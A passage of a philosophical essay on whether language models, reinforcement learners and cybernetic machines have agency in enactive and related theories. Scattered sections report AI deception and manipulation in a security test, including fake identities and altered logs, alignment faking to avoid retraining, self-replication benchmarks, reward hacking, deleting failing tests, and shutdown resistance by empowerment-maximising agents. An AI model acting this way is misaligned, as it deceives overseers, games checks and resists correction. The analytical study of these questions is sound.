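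Engineers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model produces one token, software adds it to the text, and the model processes the longer text to produce the next.

According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), a language model on its own has less agency than a thermostat, which has a sensor and a switch. Engineers give the model a comparable interface by letting its output run programs, search the web or save notes, which makes it a *language-model agent*, such as a software agent that looks for bugs.

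Even with this interface, the agent does not meet the requirements of second-order cybernetics. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) classifies the most common machine-learning architectures as first-order control, which lacks an outer loop like the one that switches between goals in Pangaro's mouse. A software agent that decides to read the error log before changing any code does something like switching goals, but the user supplied the overall goal. In von Foerster's model, the nervous system's activity changes its own operating rules. Ordinary language-model agents lack this loop too, because what they write does not change the weights that shape their output.

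### Individuality, norms and the source of action

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three enactive conditions for agency to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that language models fail two of them, individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the third, interactional asymmetry.

On one view, a language model lacks individuality because it neither produces nor maintains itself. People build it, store it and keep its computers running, and answering a question does not change its weights. The system itself is also hard to identify. It could be the weights, the text they are processing or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

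Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, find the same problem with a weaker requirement, that observers can tell an agent from its surroundings and recognize it again later. Suppose two users each ask an assistant to remember a birthday, and both assistants run on the same weights. The only difference between the assistants is the text that software gives the model. If someone pastes the first user's text into the second conversation, the first assistant's promises appear there too. Saved notes make an agent more consistent, but Perrier and Bennett point out that its continuity then depends on how someone selects and summarizes the record.

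One could reply that the individual is a single long run, with its task and its notes, just as an individual bacterium is one cell rather than the genome it shares with its relatives. This makes it possible to count agents, but a run does not satisfy the enactive condition, because users and software decide where it begins and ends, whereas a cell produces its own boundary.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks normativity because it is not precarious and the loss function that shaped it is external to its operations. They add that models often repeat unproductive answers and recognize their mistakes only when prompted. This behavioural evidence is weaker now that software agents test and revise their own code without being asked. The other two reasons do not depend on performance, and an agent that found all its mistakes would still lose nothing by leaving them uncorrected.

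Language models partly meet the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets the model going, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes the course of its own output. Tools and planning increase its contribution. An agent that works for hours on a one-line request initiates most of its exchanges with files and programs, so engineering has done more to satisfy asymmetry than the other conditions.

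Barandiaran and Almendros suggest how language models could seem like agents without being agents. They distinguish *actions*, which an agent defines for itself, from *operations*, which someone else interprets as leading to an end. On this view, booking a table is an action when a person does it and an operation when a model does it. They call language models "interlocutor automata" and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". People wrote the training texts for their own purposes, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful speech. Further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. On this account, a chatbot can therefore produce a well-formed apology without regretting anything.

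### Conversation with an automaton

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, ask what this verdict implies for people who talk to chatbots. In enactive theory, people engage in *participatory sense-making* when each brings their own norms to an interaction and together they create a meaning that neither could have created alone. For example, a friend who hears the same complaint repeatedly may get tired of it, or worry, and try to change how the speaker sees the problem. A chatbot has no such concerns, so Cuffari and colleagues classify talking to one as *susceptive sense-making* rather than participatory sense-making, because only the human takes up the meaning and carries it forward.

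They suggest that users must do more interpretive work when their interlocutor offers less resistance. They report no experiment, but they cite a study of early ChatGPT conversations in which users made an effort to stop the chatbot from answering before they had finished setting up a request. This evidence shows that the work is uneven, but it doesn't show that only one side is autonomous, since adults also do most of the work in a conversation with a toddler, who is autonomous on any enactive account. The claim that chatbots are not autonomous depends on the three conditions for agency.

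A second-order cyberneticist might look for autonomy in a system larger than the model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes generative AI and its users as a loop in which each adapts to the other. This loop can help sustain itself, since people's use of a model brings in money and data that its developer can use to build the next one. But any closure belongs to the whole system, including the users and the developer. The model is only one component, which the developer can replace with a better one.

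### Expectations and errors

Interactivism requires a system to anticipate the results of its interactions, and sometimes to discover that it was wrong. Each failed prediction changes a language model's weights during training, but these predictions do not meet the requirement, because the next word in a book is not the result of anything the model did.

A software agent comes closer. Suppose it changes a line of code, writes that the program should now run, and runs it. The program crashes, and the agent tries something else. Its expectation was false by one of Bickhard's two standards of failure, because the interaction did not go as expected. If the agent compares what it wrote with the result, it also detects the mismatch. If it merely responds to the words "program crashed", it is more like the bacterium that tumbles whenever its energy is low, whatever the cause.

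Bickhard's other standard is that an activity fails if it does not help to maintain the system. Crashing someone else's program does not affect whether the agent continues to exist. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses Bickhard's account to deny that purely computational processes have intrinsic normativity. An interactivist can therefore say that the mismatches the agent registers are not errors *for the agent*, as Bickhard would say of the gas boiler.

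### Reward as an external norm

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system through the consequences of what it does. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called a *reward*. It learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward, or *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose going left brings an immediate reward of 1, while going right brings nothing for two steps and then a reward of 2. If γ is 0.9, going right is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and the agent learns to go right. If γ is 0.5, going right is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and it learns to go left. Someone has to choose both the rewards and γ.

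Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask two questions about such systems. One is whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and the other is whether the standard of success comes from the system itself. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and the two researchers find it closer to enactive theory than most AI, but they do not consider the two equivalent. Their answers form a rough scale:

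| Kind of system | How it evaluates success | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It does not, and relies on labels or other outside signals | The people who supply the data |
| Symbolic planning | It checks whether stated conditions hold | Goals that people specify in advance |
| Feedback control | It tracks its distance from a set-point | The designer's target |
| Reinforcement learning | It learns from rewards, including delayed ones | The designer's reward function |
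| Intrinsic motivation | It uses internal signals, such as progress in learning | Partly the agent's experience |

Rafiee and Sutton group language models with supervised learning because the models learn to imitate text that people wrote. Many models now also learn by reinforcement, from people's ratings or automated tests. This lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts, but the standard for judging those attempts still comes from the raters or tests.

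*Intrinsic motivation* is the hardest case on the scale. Suppose a robot gets a reward equal to the improvement in its predictions of where a ball will land. If its average error falls from 10 centimetres to 4, it gets 6 units, but if the error then falls to 3, it gets only 1. The robot can soon get more reward by turning to something else, and nobody has to choose its next subject. But the designer decided that learning should count as success, and if she reversed the sign of the reward, the robot would avoid learning just as readily.

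A mutation could likewise make an animal enjoy the taste of a poison, so a signal that can be reversed may still serve a norm. But the animal would die, because its pleasure would no longer track what its body needs. Its reward signal can therefore be wrong by a standard that comes from its own organization. In most reinforcement-learning agents, the reward can't be wrong in this way. For example, OpenAI reported in 2016 that an agent in a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon and collect points instead of finishing the race. The designers had wanted it to win, but it got more reward by circling, and neither circling nor finishing affected whether it continued to exist.

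Rewarding a robot for keeping its battery charged would tie the reward to self-maintenance, but only slightly, because recharging does little to maintain the robot. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no existing method has achieved full autonomy in the enactive sense, in which norms arise from the agent's own organization. Their conclusion covers research on active inference, which treats evaluation as the reduction of expected surprise.

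### Abilities that appear with scale

Researchers often describe an ability as "emergent" if small language models lack it and larger ones have it. Arithmetic with long numbers is a typical example. This meaning of "emergent" is different from the one used in theories of autonomy.

Some of these jumps depend on how the ability is measured. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5 will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8, this rises to 11%, and at 0.95 to 60%. A steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Kim, 2024) mentions the view that apparent emergence reflects the benchmark and is not a property of the model.

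Even when an ability appears suddenly, Kim considers a neural network's predictive capacity only weakly emergent. No single artificial neuron can predict the next word, but the network's elements and the mathematical rules that connect them fully determine what it predicts. She concludes that this gives no reason to speak of emergent agency. The conclusion is reasonable, but it cannot rest only on the fact that the parts determine the predictions, because a living cell can also be weakly emergent.

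Organizational emergence requires differentiated parts that maintain one another. Training does produce differentiated parts. For instance, one group of weights may find an earlier occurrence of a word while another copies what followed it, and the second is useful only if the first works. But once training ends, neither group maintains the other, because both last as long as the file that stores them, whether or not either works.

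During training, the resemblance to an organism is closer. Many training programs use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight and nothing restores it, 37% of its original value will remain after 10,000 steps. Training restores groups of weights that help reduce the loss, and other groups fade. Parts that depend on each other can therefore survive or disappear together, much like habits. However, the program that restores them is separate from them, and it restores whatever lowers the loss that people have chosen. If people changed the training data, the same program would erase what it had built.

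### Thresholds without self-maintenance

Other theories of agency set a weaker requirement than self-maintenance, or a different one. *From Text to Life* (2024) describes a permissive understanding common in artificial life research, on which most language-model agents count as autonomous because they have some control over how they act. It also treats autonomy as something that exists only from an observer's point of view. On that assumption, a language model that stays dormant until someone uses it can still count as autonomous, provided that observers find it useful to describe the model that way while it runs.

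van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a stricter threshold that does not require life or consciousness. What an agent does must depend on its surroundings, on its repertoire of possible actions and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. In pursuing the goals that nature or a designer gave it, an agent can also form new ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may go on to try the stone on anything it finds. Its behaviour is then *authentic*, because it reflects the monkey's own history.

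Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that, by this standard, the language models of their time were not yet agents, since people prescribed what the models should learn and how. They think one can make a case, however, that the "generative agents" in a 2023 simulation of a small town were genuine agents within the simulation. A language model controlled these characters, which remembered their experiences, made plans and changed them in response to what happened.

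They say that single-celled organisms, by contrast, regulate themselves but are not authentic, because their responses seem to depend on what kind of organism they are rather than on individual learning. Enactivists hold the reverse, that the bacterium is an agent and the simulated character is not. The authenticity threshold accounts for why two dogs from the same litter can want different things, which metabolism does not. But it needs to specify how much individual history is enough, because whether a bacterium tumbles depends on the sugar concentration it met a few seconds earlier.

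Fourie's typology distinguishes eight kinds of agency instead of setting one threshold for all of them. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A *legal agent* can create or change rights and duties by acting. A company is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency. Individual, legal, non-human agency is controversial, but Fourie thinks it may be worth considering for AI systems whose actions nobody can trace to a particular human decision. A court could recognize a software agent's contracts without deciding whether anything is good or bad for the agent.

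*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) extends the idea of conferred status beyond the law. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim means taking on commitments that other people track. On this view, normative standing is a position within human practices, and a language model lacks it because people assess its output but it does not track anyone's commitments. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the idea that social convention could settle what language models are. Conventions determine who can sign a contract, but they cannot explain why sugar was good for bacteria before people existed.

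The easiest threshold for software agents to meet is an interpretive one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett the view that a system has beliefs and desires if one can interpret its behaviour as rational given those beliefs and desires. On this view, a software agent wants to fix a bug if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it wants to, regardless of what it is made of or who gave it the goal.

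This account fits how people understand one another, but several interpretations of the same behaviour can work equally well. Suppose a software agent deletes a test that its code keeps failing. It might want to please the user, to finish quickly or to make the test report look clean, and all three goals predict the deletion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this problem for language models in particular, because researchers are often unsure of both the models' beliefs and their goals. The three goals may predict different behaviour in a new situation, for example if the user says that she will read every test herself. If no situation distinguishes them, a follower of Dennett can accept that there is no further fact about what the agent wants.

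An enactivist can use the same predictions and still ask why it should matter to the agent whether it gets what it wants. The two views conflict only if the interpretive view is also meant to answer that question.

### A goal that nobody assigned

Fourie describes an incident disclosed in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cyber-security test, an unreleased Anthropic model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which are goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach an explicit goal.

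Such a goal has at least two possible explanations. The model may have deceived people only to complete its task, in which case it chose how to reach an end that others had supplied. Alternatively, its training may have rewarded reaching the target by any method, and left it with a general tendency to deceive. Testers could try to separate these explanations by giving the model tasks in which deception does not help. If it still deceived people, the deception would not be just a means of completing the task.

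Neither explanation gives the model a norm of its own in the enactive sense, which requires that pursuing the goal help maintain the system that pursues it. Nothing in Fourie's account of the incident suggests that the model's survival depended on the result. The goal's origin in training does not by itself rule out such a norm, since sheepdogs have their own goals even though breeding shaped them.

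Fourie also mentions evidence that some AI systems create a false impression of sharing their developers' values, and this kind of deception is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model did this during training because training would otherwise change its goals. Its behaviour would then help to preserve the disposition that produced it, as a habit does, and it would be responding to a threat, as adaptivity requires. But the disposition would not be precarious, because if the developers stopped training, it would stay in the weights indefinitely without the model doing anything. An enactivist could therefore still deny that the model was autonomous, but not on the grounds that its behaviour did nothing to sustain itself.

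### An agent that pays for its own computing

An agent that copied itself to new computers and paid for them would go further towards autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests some of the abilities this would take. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, installing the model on other computers and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

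This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeded in only 7% of independent attempts would pass it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The models could rent servers and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The Institute concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. In a trends report that December, it said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests covered separate steps under controlled conditions. If four steps each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

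Being able to copy itself would not make an agent self-maintaining, since a copy of a model's weights can sit on a disk for years without maintaining anything. Self-maintenance does not require reproduction either, since mules maintain themselves but usually cannot reproduce.

Paying for a computer is a better candidate. An agent might rent a server for $2 an hour and earn $3 an hour by translating documents. If its account reaches zero, the hosting company deletes its files. If the work stops when the agent has $48 left, it can run for another 24 hours. When its balance falls to $20, it starts to look for new customers, and if it finds none, it moves to a cheaper server.

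Unlike an ordinary program, this agent acts to keep its power on, and it switches methods as conditions change. That looks like recursive self-maintenance, so on an account where autonomy comes in degrees, the agent should count as having some degree of autonomy. This would hold even if a person had told the agent to stay solvent, just as the chemists' purpose did not remove the copied bacterium's norms.

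A theorist who requires closure of constraints will point out that the agent does not make or repair the server. It only helps pay for repairs, as a firm renting an office helps pay for the building's upkeep. The agent is precarious only because the hosting company deletes the files of customers who do not pay. If the company stored the files instead, the agent would be more like a dormant spore, and another customer could use the server in the meantime.

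The agent's ability to copy itself also makes it harder to identify the individual. If ten copies share one account, deleting one saves $2 an hour and may help the other nine survive. The group would then be the system that maintains itself, and a copy that worked only to keep itself running could harm the group.

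## What the theories require of a designer

An agent that rents its own server has something to lose only because the hosting company deletes the files of customers who do not pay. To build an agent with norms of its own, an engineer would have to make the agent's existence depend more directly on what it does. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) derive two design principles for this from the enactive concepts of constitutive autonomy and adaptivity.

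### Identity and regulation

The identity principle requires a system to be "capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of description". The regulation principle requires it to "actively regulate its ongoing sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint", a limit it must stay within. Froese and Ziemke consider both principles necessary for sense-making but do not claim they are sufficient for agency.

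A cleaning robot that drives to its charger when its battery falls below 20% does not satisfy the identity principle. A factory decided which parts belong to it, and it remains the same system whether it is on or off, whereas a living thing dies when its processes stop. Many roboticists add a "value system" to give a robot motives, for example by programming it to rate a low battery as bad, but Froese and Ziemke argue that only a system that generates its own identity can have goals of its own.

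The phrase "at some level of description" allows for the fact that the same thing can look autonomous or not, depending on which parts and relations an observer picks out. It may also let a robot with a durable body and self-sustaining habits qualify as autonomous, if a network of habits can count as an identity.

The regulation principle excludes a robot whose gauge only lights a lamp for its owner, because the reading does not change what the robot does. Froese and Ziemke deliberately left open where the constraint must come from, and this determines whether the principle also excludes the robot that drives to its charger. If a designer may impose the constraint, the robot satisfies the principle, and researchers can use it to study regulation on its own. The robot fails if the constraint has to come from the system's own identity, because an empty battery does not end its existence.

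Froese and Ziemke illustrate the problem with imposed constraints using an imaginary robot that Paul Bourgine and John Stewart described. The robot moves around on a table and, by Bourgine and Stewart's definition, is cognitive as long as it neither stops nor falls off. If an experimenter added a rule that it must stay on the left half, it would no longer be cognitive once it crossed the middle, even though crossing matters only to the experimenter. The cleaning robot's battery threshold is just as arbitrary. Raising it from 20% to 50% would send the robot home earlier, but the robot would not cease to exist at either level.

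Designers also have a practical reason to want a system that maintains itself. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but if its sensor fails, nothing in the loop repairs it. Engineers can add a module that detects faults, but then something has to monitor that module. A self-producing system maintains its regulatory machinery along with the rest of itself. Froese and Ziemke therefore expect such systems to be more robust, and engineers could test this without settling whether the systems have norms.

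### Designing the conditions for an agent

If a designer writes a norm into an agent, the norm seems to belong to the designer, not the agent. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers should design an environment in which an agent can form, and should have "no direct influence at all" on the agent itself. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI because it appears to rule out both designing an agent by hand and evolving one. In evolutionary robotics, too, someone must decide beforehand what counts as an individual.

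Arnellos and colleagues also offered design guidelines in their 2008 article on artificial agents. Under their theory, autonomy cannot be added as a separate module, which limits what such guidelines can recommend. The theory's requirements of process closure and interaction closure describe the finished agent, and an engineer would still need to work out what to build first.

Designing only the conditions may not be a coherent aim. Suppose a program always produces the same creature from the same starting state. A designer tries a million starting states and keeps the one whose creature behaves as she wants. She has chosen the creature's norms as surely as if she had written them. So if having no direct influence means not determining the result, a designer can design only the conditions and still have direct influence.

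A better criterion, suggested by the perfect copy of a bacterium, is that an agent has its own norms if it needs certain things to go on existing. The copy has such needs, even though chemists arranged for it to have them. By this criterion, a designer may even write a rule that serves one of the agent's norms. If the cleaning robot really did fall apart without regular charging, driving to the charger would be good for it, no matter who had written the instruction, but writing the instruction would not by itself create the need to charge.

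Someone who built agents with their own norms would have about as much control over them as a winemaker has over her yeast. The winemaker chooses the strain, the sugar and the temperature. The yeast breaks down the sugar for energy and produces alcohol as waste, but she cannot make it continue once there is more alcohol than it can tolerate, often at around 15%. The designer could likewise choose the agents' materials and energy supply, and decide which agents to keep. But to make a task matter to an agent, she would have to link it to something the agent needed.

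De Loor and colleagues propose a more active role for people, who would guide the agent as it develops. They argue that research on embodied AI has concentrated on the agent and neglected how its environment changes along with it. In their proposal, the environment also evolves and includes human partners. One reason for involving people is that the processes by which an agent develops become harder to design as the agent becomes more complex, and guidance could make up for some of this difficulty. Another is that an agent left alone in a virtual world might come to make distinctions useful to no one else. If it developed with people, it could make distinctions relevant to both itself and them.

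Guidance from a human partner could make an agent easier to understand and more useful, but it does not give the agent anything to lose. De Loor and colleagues treat enaction as a metaphor for AI and doubt that machines can have first-hand experience. If a human partner merely corrects the agent whenever it does something unwanted, the partner still sets the standard. A baby's parents also correct her, but she needs the food and warmth they provide. An artificial agent would have to depend on its partners in a comparable way before their guidance could affect norms of its own.

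### Empowerment

Instead of listing an agent's goals, a designer could give it a general quantity to increase, which it would calculate from its own situation. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that *empowerment* is a suitable quantity. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent senses afterwards. The idea is to treat the link from actions to later sensor states as a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, or the most information that the choice of action could send through it:

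E = max I(S′; A) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is its next sensor state. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions.

Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can try to move north, south, east or west, and senses which tile it is on.

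- In the open, the four moves lead to four different tiles. If each move has a probability of 1/4, the uncertainty about the next tile is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.
- In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leave the robot where it is. It can end up on any of three tiles, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.
- If someone traps the robot under a heavy box, all four moves leave it on the same tile. There is no uncertainty to remove, so empowerment is 0 bits.

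Empowerment is also zero if the sensor fails, or if the readings vary at random regardless of what the robot does. A robot that tries to maximize empowerment will tend to leave corners and avoid boxes, although nobody has told it that either is bad.

Guckelsberger and Salge propose that zero empowerment marks the limit of an agent's viability, because an agent that cannot affect what it senses cannot get what it needs. They point out that an agent can use the empowerment it has to avoid losing all of it, and they compare this circularity to the way a cell maintains its own organization. They also consider empowerment a better guide to viability than a battery gauge, because switching off a robot with a full battery reduces its empowerment to zero. They infer that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to prevent people from shutting it down.

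They concede that maximizing empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious, and that empowerment is not truly emergent when a designer builds it in. They claim only that empowerment is intrinsic enough to give an already precarious agent real concerns.

An ordinary robot that is switched off for a week has no empowerment during that week, and then works as before. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that switching off current robots does them little harm, because they don't need constant repair. Conversely, a deeply sedated patient can neither move nor notice anything, so her empowerment is close to zero if it is measured at her muscles and senses. Yet she can still recover, and she wakes up once her liver has cleared the drug. The measure works for any boundary between agent and world, so one could count what her liver does as an action, but then someone has to choose the boundary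 that gives the right answer.

The designer also has to choose how far ahead the agent looks. A television with 1,024 channels offers 10 bits of empowerment, while a kitchen with four kinds of food offers 2. An animal that considered only its next action would choose the television and starve. One that looked further ahead would choose the kitchen, because starving would leave it with no options.

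Empowerment can be a good guide to survival for an animal, but its options are valuable because they help it survive. A durable robot does not need options for that purpose. If a programmer set it to minimize its empowerment, it would move into the tightest corner it could find and stay there unharmed.

### Active inference

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, look for a source of value in neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. The principle starts from the observation that a system that stays organized keeps returning to a limited range of states. A person's body temperature, for example, stays near 37 °C. A sensory state outside the usual range is improbable for that kind of system. The principle defines a sensory state's *surprise* as −ln p, where p is the state's probability, which is the same formula as a language model's training loss.

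A system cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate *free energy*, which is never less than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. *Active inference* means choosing actions that keep free energy low.

The principle covers a great deal more than agents. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam can fall into step, and one can describe each of them as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues accept this and call it "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system compares possible courses of action and selects the one with the least *expected* free energy:

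expected free energy = −(instrumental value + epistemic value)

An action has high instrumental value when the agent expects it to lead to outcomes the agent prefers, and high epistemic value when the agent expects to learn something from it. Suppose a simulated bacterium that prefers rising sugar gives running an instrumental value of 1.5 and an epistemic value of 0.5, for a total of 2. It gives tumbling values of 0.5 and 2, for a total of 2.5, so the bacterium tumbles. Once it has learned what tumbling does, the epistemic value of tumbling might fall to 0.5. Tumbling would then total 1, which is less than the 2 for running, so the bacterium would run.

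Kiverstein and colleagues argue that an artificial agent could have an intrinsic norm if its standard of success were to keep expected free energy as low as possible. The agent would judge how well it was doing from changes in free energy. They apply this to sensorimotor autonomy, so the agent would not need a metabolism. They concede that most existing models specify in advance which courses of action the agent can consider, and that their proposal has yet to be turned into formal models. They also acknowledge that a model of autonomy might itself lack autonomy, since a simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings.

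Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two objections to the claim that the mathematics fits living things. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that a system that keeps returning to the same range of states forgets its history, whereas organisms can change the range itself, as in metamorphosis. Miguel Aguilera and his co-authors studied simple linear systems and found that the principle applied only if the agent and its environment influenced each other symmetrically, which would exclude the asymmetry that agency requires. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that their models are idealizations, and that a real system can depart from the assumptions for a while and still fit them on average over time.

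This is a fair defence of the models as descriptions, but describing how an agent behaves does not establish how it ought to behave. Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit from an equation without supposing that the planet ought to follow it. The models can represent what is good for an agent only through its preferences, and in a simulation the modeller can set these to anything. A simulated bacterium that preferred poison would minimize its expected free energy by swimming toward the poison, which would not harm it.

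Friston's own view offers a possible answer. In his view, an organism's model of the world is organized around the belief that the organism will continue to exist, and it has to act to keep this belief true. A programmer can give a simulated agent the same belief, but the agent will continue to exist as long as the computer runs the program, whether or not it finds sugar.

### Regulated internal variables

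The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that machines might come to care about what they do if they had vulnerable bodies to look after. They proposed using soft materials with built-in sensors, so that a robot could detect damage and act to keep its body safe. A torn skin, unlike the cleaning robot's 20% threshold, actually makes the robot less able to keep working.

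A soft skin makes a robot fragile but not necessarily precarious. To be precarious, the skin would have to wear out unless the robot's own activity renewed it, and that activity would have to depend on the skin. Otherwise, the robot could sit safely on a shelf for years. Vulnerability to damage brings a robot closer to having a stake in its actions, but the robot would also have to help produce the body it protects.

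Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a more general way to make an agent regulate itself. *Interoception* is the sensing of one's own internal state, such as hunger or a racing heart. The machine version has internal variables with preferred ranges, such as energy or motor temperature. A reading that merely goes to a display does not count as interoceptive, because the variable has to influence what the agent does. In one version, the agent subtracts a cost for leaving the preferred ranges from its reward for the task:

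r = r_task − λc

Here c is the penalty, and λ is its weight. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, but the trip would heat its motor to 15 °C above the preferred range, with a penalty of 1 per degree. Resting brings no reward and no penalty. If λ is 1, the delivery is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot rests. If λ is 0.2, the delivery is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so it goes.

Candia-Rivera says this arrangement may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this, because a reward of 100 for the parcel would outweigh the overheating even when λ is 1. To address this, the full framework adds a layer that prioritizes actions that restore stability. But the designer still chooses the variables, their ranges and how urgently the agent must protect them.

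Some of Candia-Rivera's "viability variables" have nothing to do with the agent's existence. One example is an assistant that guides people with dementia through daily tasks, and whose variables include an estimate of the user's confusion. When it predicts that confusion will rise, it slows down or simplifies the task. This could be very good design, but the confusion is bad for the user, and the assistant will keep running either way. Candia-Rivera acknowledges that artificial systems have no existential concern, uses "meaning" in a strictly operational sense, and says that researchers have not yet fully validated the framework.

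It also warns that an agent with something like a drive for self-preservation might refuse demanding work or break off an interaction to protect its own stability. It recommends safeguards that include limiting such drives and tying the internal variables to safety rules, ethical guidelines and the task. These are sensible precautions for a care assistant. Unlike a winemaker, who cannot set the priorities of yeast, the designer can use them to decide in advance that the user's needs come before the assistant's stability.

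## Machines and chemical systems built to meet the requirements

Machines that hold internal variables within preferred ranges are much older than the proposals for interoceptive assistants. Researchers have also simulated robots with self-sustaining habits, built robots that digest food, and assembled cells from purified molecules. One can ask how much of itself each system maintains through its own activity and who or what sets the limits it must stay within, even for systems that predate Froese and Ziemke's two design principles.

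### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how the nervous system could be a mechanism and still produce adaptive behaviour.

The machine has four units, each with a magnet that can swing either way from a central position. The magnet's position controls the current its unit sends out, and each magnet responds to the currents from all four units, including its own, which makes 16 connections. Each connection has a strength and a direction, so an operator can set 32 values by hand, according to the website Strix Research.

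Two simplified units are enough to show why the settings matter. Let x and y be the distances of two magnets from the centre, and suppose that:

- x changes at the rate −x + 2y;
- y changes at the rate −y + 2x.

Each magnet would return to the centre if the other stayed there, but when both can move, they move away from it. Adding the two rates gives x + y, so the sum of the distances grows in proportion to itself. Reversing one connection makes y change at the rate −y − 2x. The effects of the two connections on x² + y² then cancel out, so this quantity falls at a rate of twice its own value and both magnets return to the centre.

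Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch that could make such changes without an operator. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The values come from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swings too far from the centre, its switch steps to the next position, and steps again if the magnet stays out of bounds. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine comes to rest only when its behaviour keeps the critical variable within desirable limits. Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. If an experimenter reverses a connection by hand, the switches step until they reach a combination that works with the new wiring.

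Random stepping is practical only because the machine is small. If one combination in ten were stable, the machine would need ten tries on average. But a machine with 100 units, each with an even chance of being right on any try, would need an average of 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or about 10³⁰, to get them all right at once. If each unit could keep a good setting while the others went on stepping, each would need only two tries on average. A large ultrastable machine therefore needs parts that can settle separately.

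The homeostat satisfies the regulation principle only if the principle allows a designer to choose the limits. A magnet that stays at the end of its range damages neither itself nor the switches. If Ashby had set the limits further apart, the only difference would have been that the machine came to rest in some states that it actually left. The homeostat does not satisfy the identity principle, because its four units would remain the same machine if they were switched off and stored.

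### Pask's electrochemical ear

Ashby's switches could change only the connections he had supplied. In the late 1950s, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask made a device that could grow new ones. When he passed a current between electrodes in a metal salt solution, fine metal threads formed. Threads that carried too little current dissolved, so the threads competed for the limited current.

Pask trained the device by giving it more current when its response to sound came closer to the one he wanted. He reported that after about half a day it could distinguish between tones of about 50 and 100 vibrations per second, although he had not given it a microphone. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* describes this "ear" and two of his other inventions, a light show that responded to sound and a machine that taught keyboard skills.

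Cariani (1998) explains why making a sensor differs from learning to use one. Sensors determine which distinctions a device can make. A robot whose only sensor is a thermometer can learn a lot about temperature, but no change to its program will let it hear. Cariani says a device gains "epistemic autonomy" to the extent that it can choose its own basic features for describing the world. In his interpretation, Pask's device did this by making its own sensor.

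*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* compares the ear with an "evolved radio", the result of an experiment in which a program bred electronic circuits that were supposed to oscillate. Some of the circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified the signal. Nobody had designed a radio receiver, but these circuits scored well because the signal oscillated.

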